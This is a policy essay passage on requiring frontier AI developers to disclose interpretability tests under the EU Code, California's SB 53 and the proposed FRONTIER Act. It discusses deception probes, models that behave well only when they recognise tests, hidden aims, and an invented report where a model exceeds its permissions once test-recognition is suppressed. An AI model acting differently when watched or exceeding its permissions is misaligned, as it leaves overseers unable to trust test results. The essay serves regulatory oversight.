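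In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei explains that Anthropic had supported transparency laws because in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew what form the risks would take. Disclosure would give legislators the evidence to write well-aimed rules. He now considers the risks clear enough for binding regulation. He proposes requiring qualified third parties to test the largest models for cyber risk, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research that could accelerate the other three, and letting the government block models that fail. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) described these ideas as going far beyond anything under serious consideration in Washington.

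Neither the essay nor the legislative framework that Anthropic (2026) published with it mentions interpretability. Under the framework, developers would publish summaries of their testing methods and results, and independent evaluators would see the unredacted reports and have access to each developer's most capable models. The framework does not specify whether that access includes weights or activations, although a regulator could intervene if an evaluator had too little access to do the job properly.

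Anthropic's researchers published the J-lens a month later, so this does not mean that the company had lost confidence in interpretability. It probably wanted the law to name risks and let testers choose the techniques, since the framework prescribes almost no testing methods. However, nobody can cite Amodei or Anthropic as supporting an interpretability mandate. The conditional remark of 2023 is the closest any of these documents comes to supporting one.

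Anthropic supports compulsory testing, but according to Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026), it declined in September to give its latest model to a leading British safety institute. A company can consistently support a rule for all developers while refusing a voluntary request that applies only to itself. But if a company that campaigns for outside testing sometimes refuses it, regulators can hardly rely on other companies to disclose voluntarily.

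### What existing rules already cover

Several rules already require developers to report some white-box tests, but none clearly requires a developer that ran no such test to say so.

| Rule | Must the developer report a white-box test? | Who receives the report? | Must it say that it ran none? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Code's Model Report | Yes, if the result helps to explain a systemic risk | The AI Office | No |
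| The Code's public summary | At most in outline | The public | No |
| California's SB 53 | In summary, if the test was part of a risk assessment under the developer's own framework | The public | No |
| New York's RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315 | Probably on similar terms | The public and state officials | Not if they follow California |
| The federal FRONTIER Act (a bill) | On similar terms to California | The public, with any redacted passages going to the Commerce Department | No |

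The Code's Model Report is the most demanding of these. In the text that Zacherl reproduces, Measure 7.2 requires the developer to justify in detail why the model's risks are acceptable, describe the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would fail, and explain how the company decided to proceed. A developer whose case for release relied on a deception probe would have to explain that reliance. Measure 7.3 requires a description of how evaluators ran and scored each test, along with *all* evaluation results relevant to understanding the systemic risks, so a developer cannot report only the reassuring probe results.

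The Model Report still has gaps for interpretability. Signatories must supply at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, so that the AI Office can judge the results for itself. Those samples contain most of what the Office needs to assess a behavioural test, but they include only text, so the Office could not tell whether a probe had read the model's activations correctly.

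The results may also arrive late. The AI Office normally receives the Model Report by the time the model goes on the market. If the Office considers a signatory to be acting in good faith, the signatory may send the full report up to 15 business days later, as long as it submits an interim version at once. The interim version must contain the justification for release but can omit the documentation of evaluations under Measure 7.3. While people are already using the model, the Office could read that a white-box test supports the release and then wait three weeks to learn how the test worked.

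A signatory that ran no white-box tests does not have to say so, but an official could often infer this from what it does have to report. Measure 7.3 requires signatories to describe what access evaluators had, and evaluators without access to activations cannot have run a probe. The Office could then ask for the reason, because signatories must record why they chose particular methods.

The public learns much less, because Measure 10.2 requires signatories to publish a summary of the Model Report only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or mitigate systemic risks. The summary needs only high-level descriptions of the results, and signatories may remove sensitive commercial information.

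California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, relies more on publication. By the time a large developer deploys a new frontier model, it must publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results and how far third parties were involved. This requirement covers only assessments conducted under the developer's own published safety framework. A company that included interpretability tests in its framework would have to report on them, but a competitor could run the same tests as "research" without reporting them.

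*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes the New York and Illinois laws as similar frameworks inspired by California's SB 53. If their reporting duties follow California's, a developer in either state can also avoid reporting interpretability testing by leaving interpretability out of its own framework.

The FRONTIER Act, the bill before the U.S. House of Representatives, takes the same approach but has a stronger rule on honesty. A developer could not knowingly make an inaccurate statement in its pre-release report or "convey a false impression" about any subject the report must cover. Violations would carry a penalty of up to $1 million a day, though statements made reasonably and in good faith would be exempt. A developer would be taking a serious legal risk if it wrote "our assessments found no sign of deception" after one of its probes had detected such signs, even if the sentence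 was literally true of the assessments it had chosen to count.

The bill, which would bring the three states' frontier laws under federal control, is unlikely to pass soon. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported that its sponsor, Representative Jay Obernolte, hoped for a hearing in November and thought Congress could combine the AI bills for a vote in December. But the bill will lapse if it hasn't passed when this Congress ends in early January, and Democrats will then hold both chambers. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, think it unclear what form Congress's work on AI will take, and expect that the states may move faster.

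Legislators may well be more willing to add a line requiring disclosure than to require testing. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of American and foreign rules by a Washington research centre, found that modest state proposals mirroring industry practice had become law, while the most pro-regulatory ones had failed. Some developers already publish white-box results in their system cards, so a duty to disclose would mainly require them to do so consistently.

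### What disclosure adds to an outcome-based code

The commenter in the 2025 exchange described the Code as "outcome based", which suggests an objection to disclosure. If a code judges developers by whether they keep risk acceptable, it should not matter which tests they used to assess the risk, and a report on interpretability would be unnecessary paperwork.

For some risks, interpretability testing adds little. If specialists give a model the best available tools and further training, and it still cannot help anyone make a pathogen, an account of its activations would hardly change the assessment. A developer could reasonably write one line about interpretability in that part of the report, or nothing.

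For loss of control, the AI Office cannot observe the outcome and has only the developer's argument that the risk is acceptable. Suppose a developer writes that its model took no unauthorised action in 2,000 test tasks, and that this was not because the model recognised the tests. An official can check the first claim by reading transcripts. The second may rest entirely on an analysis of activations, which the official cannot check without details of the method.

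A clean result deserves more trust when the analysis misses fewer faults. In the earlier invented example of 1,000 models, a clean result from the better test was far more reassuring than one from the weaker test, but a developer could report either as "our test found nothing".

Disclosure matters most when a developer uses an interpretability test to support a safety claim. A well-designed duty would require full details of such tests and a brief mention of others. Developers would not have to write up every exploratory experiment, but they could not cite tests that nobody else can assess as evidence of safety.

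Anthropic proposes a useful standard for how much to publish. An outsider who reads a company's public risk report should be able to reach much the same overall conclusion about the level of risk as someone with all the company's information. A report would fail this standard if it left out an analysis of activations that changed the company's view of a model.

Full details would also make a justification easier to revise. Under Measure 7.2, the developer states when its reasoning would no longer hold. A developer that relied on a particular probe could state that its justification fails if the probe misses more than a certain share of faulty models. If outside researchers later published such a finding, the developer would have to update its Model Report.

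Reports from several developers could also supply some of the missing error rates. One company may be able to afford only ten altered models with planted faults, far too few to show that a test rarely misses. If six companies each tried the same method on ten models, they would have 60 cases between them. If the method caught every fault, 59 cases would be enough to show a miss rate below 5%. Combining the results would be valid only if the method worked about equally well on each company's models, and the reports would help show whether it did.

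### Selective reporting

When those who run tests choose which results to publish, the published results can look better than the full set, as happened with antidepressants. In 2008 researchers compared US Food and Drug Administration records with medical journals for 74 antidepressant trials. The agency had judged 38 of the trials positive, and journals had published 37 of those. Of the other 36, 22 never appeared in a journal and 11 appeared in a form that suggested success. A doctor who read the journals would have thought that 94% of the trials had succeeded, but the regulator knew that the figure was 51% because companies had to register their trials with it and submit all the results.

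A developer could create the same distortion with probes, which take little work to build. Suppose it builds five, each of which catches 60% of models with a hidden aim, and their errors are independent. If a model has such an aim, the chance that at least one probe misses it is 1 − 0.6⁵, or about 92%, so a developer that reported only its most favourable probe could nearly always announce a clean result. The chance that all five miss it is 0.4⁵, or about 1%, so a clean result on every probe would be strong evidence that the model has no hidden aim. In practice, probes on the same model tend to miss the same faults, so the gap between these two probabilities would be smaller.

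The remedy in medicine is registration. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposed something similar for auditors, and developers could likewise register each white-box test meant to inform a release before starting the test. A developer's final report would then have to cover every registered test, including abandoned ones, and mention any unregistered result that contradicted the developer's safety claims. Without the last condition, a developer could run its tests informally first and register only those it expected to pass.

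This is stricter than the Code, which requires developers to disclose all relevant results but lets them decide which are relevant. Registration would not expose a company that lied about when it began a test. But employees would know, and Anthropic's framework and existing whistleblower rules would protect anyone who reported the lie.

### The penalty for looking

Having to disclose interpretability tests can also discourage developers from running them. Suppose one developer searches its model's activations, finds that the model sometimes behaved well only because it recognised that it was being tested, and publishes the finding. A competitor with a similar model does no such search. Newspapers will write about the first company's "deceptive" model, and its customers may move to the competitor. In a later lawsuit, a plaintiff might use the published finding to show that the first company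 knew of the problem.

In many markets, sellers can't easily hide bad results because buyers are suspicious of silence. If buyers know that every restaurant has had a hygiene inspection, they will assume that one hiding its score did badly, so even restaurants with average scores gain by displaying them. This reasoning fails when buyers don't know whether an inspection took place. A developer that says nothing about interpretability may have found something alarming, but at present it is often more likely that it didn't look.

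Requiring developers only to report the tests they ran could make this worse, because the safest way to avoid publishing a bad result is not to run the test. Two changes would help. The first is to reduce the penalties for problems that developers report themselves. Since 1995 the US Environmental Protection Agency has waived much of the fine for companies that discover violations through their own audits, report them promptly and correct them. The Code already gives limited protection for accidents, since signatories agree, in Zacherl's copy, that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. The AI Office could extend that principle to white-box findings, so that a developer that found a fault and dealt with it would not be worse off than one that never looked. The protection should not cover a developer that found a fault and released the model unchanged.

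### Report, or explain why not

The second change is to require developers to say so if they ran no white-box tests before release. British company law has used a similar approach since the 1990s, when companies listed in London first had to follow a code of good governance or explain why they depart from it. Measure 7.4 already requires a signatory that used no independent evaluator to justify this in its Model Report. One added sentence could extend that requirement to white-box tests.

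The two forms of the duty differ most in how they treat the developer that does nothing.

| | Report what you did | Report, or explain why not |
|---|---|---|
| A developer that ran no tests | Stays silent | States this and gives reasons |
| What silence means to a reader | Nothing definite | A breach of the rule |
| Effect on the decision to test | May discourage it | Makes avoiding it slightly costly |
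| Main way to evade it | Choose which tests to report | Give the same vague reason every time |

Vague reasons are a serious weakness of such a duty. British regulators have repeatedly complained that investors learn little from companies' explanations. Every AI developer could state in every report that interpretability techniques are not yet reliable enough, which is largely true.

The AI Office could ask a developer what supports its claim that test results carry over to ordinary use, and whether that support includes any examination of the model's internals. This would be a better question than why the developer ran no interpretability tests, because the stock answer, that interpretability is immature, would leave the claim unsupported. The developer could instead answer that it relied on realistic simulations, or that it accepts the uncertainty and has limited what the model can do.

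The duty to explain should apply only to the most capable models and mainly to loss of control. Measure 7.5 of the Code already provides one good occasion for it, because it lists a model's chain of thought becoming less legible as an example of what a Model Report should mention. A developer that reports this has lost some of its ability to monitor the model, and an official would want to know what has replaced that ability.

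### Trade secrets

Companies could object that the details would help competitors or attackers, and this is true of some details. The number of layers in a model and the composition of its training data are commercially valuable. The exact texts used to build a probe might help a user evade it. If the texts appeared online, they could also enter the training data of later models, which might then recognise the test.

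Most of what a reader needs from a disclosure is not very sensitive. A company can report a probe's miss rate, how many models researchers measured it on, and how the result affected the release without revealing much about how to build a competing model. Disclosure also exposes much less than white-box access, since nobody outside the company handles the weights.

Lawmakers have already worked out how to divide the information between regulators and the public. Under Measure 7.7 of the Code, the AI Office receives the Model Report with only the redactions that national security law requires, and the public gets a summary. The FRONTIER Act would let a developer redact its public report to protect trade secrets, its own security or public safety. The developer would have to describe and justify each redaction, keep the missing text for at least five years and send the government a complete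 copy. Anthropic would also have an independent evaluator read both versions and publish an opinion on whether the redactions were appropriate. This is probably the best safeguard, because a reader of the public version cannot tell whether a missing passage contains a trade secret or an embarrassing result.

### A sample entry

The entry below is invented. It shows how much a developer could report on one test in about a page.

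| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim under test | The model rarely exceeds its permissions in our agent tests, and this is not because it recognises them |
| Model version | Release candidate 7, with no further training since the test |
| Method | A probe finds a pattern in the activations that separates tests from ordinary use. Evaluators suppress the pattern and repeat 400 tasks |
| Coverage | The middle half of the model's layers; English text and code only |
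| Known error rates | Missed 12 of 60 models that researchers had trained to behave well only in tests (20%; 95% confidence interval 11% to 32%). Wrongly flagged 3 of 60 control models (5%; 1% to 14%). No error rate is available for faults that arise naturally |
| Finding | The model exceeded its permissions in 2 of 400 normal runs, and in 14 of 400 with the pattern suppressed |
| Control | Suppressing a random pattern of the same size gave 3 of 400 |
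| Other tests of this claim | Two registered probes gave no clear result. The same test on candidate 5 gave 22 of 400 |
| Training on the test | None |
| Effect on the decision | We withdrew the claim, delayed release by three weeks and now require human approval before the model acts outside its sandbox |

An official who reads this can assess the test's result as well as confirm that the test took place. If suppressing the pattern had made no difference, a split as uneven as 2 and 14 would occur only about once in 240 times, so chance is a poor explanation. The control, an equally large but random change, had almost no effect, so it is unlikely that the evaluators had merely damaged the model. The official can also see that candidate 5 did worse, and may ask what the developer changed between the two versions and whether the change fixed the behaviour or only hid it from this test.

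The result is still limited evidence because, as in the Sonnet 4.5 experiment, the rate with the pattern suppressed does not predict behaviour in ordinary use. Even if the test had found no problem, that would have been weak support for releasing the model without other precautions, since the miss rate might be as high as 32%.

The last line is the most useful for policy. If developers file dozens of entries and the last line always reads "none", legislators will know that the tests do not yet influence releases and that a law requiring them would be premature. The public version could omit the coverage line and keep the last one.

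### When stronger duties would fit

Disclosure is one of five duties that people may mean by mandating interpretability. The other four require more capable technology and would become reasonable at different times.

| Duty | What should come first | Who could introduce it |
|---|---|---|
| Disclose what was done, or explain why nothing was | None of the seven readiness criteria | The AI Office through guidance and information requests; a revised Code for a firm commitment |
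| Give assessors white-box access | Secure arrangements and assessors who can use them | The AI Office, by stating when the Code's existing access terms apply |
| Test by a method of the firm's choice | A repeatable procedure, feasible cost, rough error rates and some cases in which results changed a release | A revised Code |
| Use a named technique | All seven criteria for a particular risk, and evidence that no simpler test does as well | A standards body for the procedure; a revised Code for the duty, with an equivalence clause |
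| Establish a stated fact about the internals | All seven criteria, with a miss rate low enough for a clean result to justify release | A revised Code, after independent auditors had confirmed the error rates |

The first two could begin now, before the Code's review, which is due by summer 2027. In its next request for information, the AI Office could ask developers whether they examined their models' internals, and it could publish a template for the answers. At the review, drafters could add the duty to explain, which would require little work from developers and would be hard to call disproportionate.

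A duty to run interpretability tests of the developer's choice is the next realistic step. Tools such as the J-lens take little enough compute and give repeatable enough results, but no one has yet established their error rates or shown a case in which they changed a release. The standard for this duty can be lower than for the last two in the table, because the tests would only supplement behavioural ones.

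Legislators may never need to require a specific technique. They would have reason to do so only if one method clearly outperformed the rest and some developers still refused to use it. A duty to show that something is true of a model, such as that it has no hidden aims, is further off, because until a test can show this reliably, the rule would either block every release or reward developers for confident claims that nobody could check.

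Each possible decision-maker has a weakness. The AI Office can act fastest but has few specialists. A revised Code binds only the companies that accept the revision. Standards bodies are well suited to writing a detailed procedure, but they work slowly and depend on experts the companies employ.

Auditors could introduce white-box tests without a change in the law. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that promotes independent verification, praises the FRONTIER Act because it "does not freeze a single testing method into statute". Competing verifiers could adopt an interpretability test as soon as they thought it worked. But developers would choose their own verifier and might prefer one that required less. Anthropic's framework calls this "evaluator shopping" and suggests that the government rate evaluators and assign the best ones at random in high-stakes cases. Auditors are therefore better placed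 to find which tests work than to set the minimum that every developer must meet.

Whoever decides whether to make testing compulsory should state in advance what evidence would justify it. For example, they might require testing once a white-box method had found at least 80% of planted faults in trials on several companies' models, including some faults that red-teaming had missed. The exact figure matters less than choosing it before the results are known, so that neither enthusiasts nor developers can adjust it afterwards.

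The plan should also be reversible. Amodei warns, from experience with Anthropic's voluntary policy, that minor requirements on a fixed list can end up taking 95% of compliance effort. If no disclosed test has affected a release after two reviews of the Code, the drafters should drop the duty to explain or limit it to models whose reasoning nobody can read.

The evidence for moving to a stronger duty should not come only from developers' reports, because a company that expects a successful test to become compulsory has a reason to call its results inconclusive. The AI Office would get more reliable evidence if it or evaluators it chose ran the trials on altered models and used the developers' reports to decide which methods to try.
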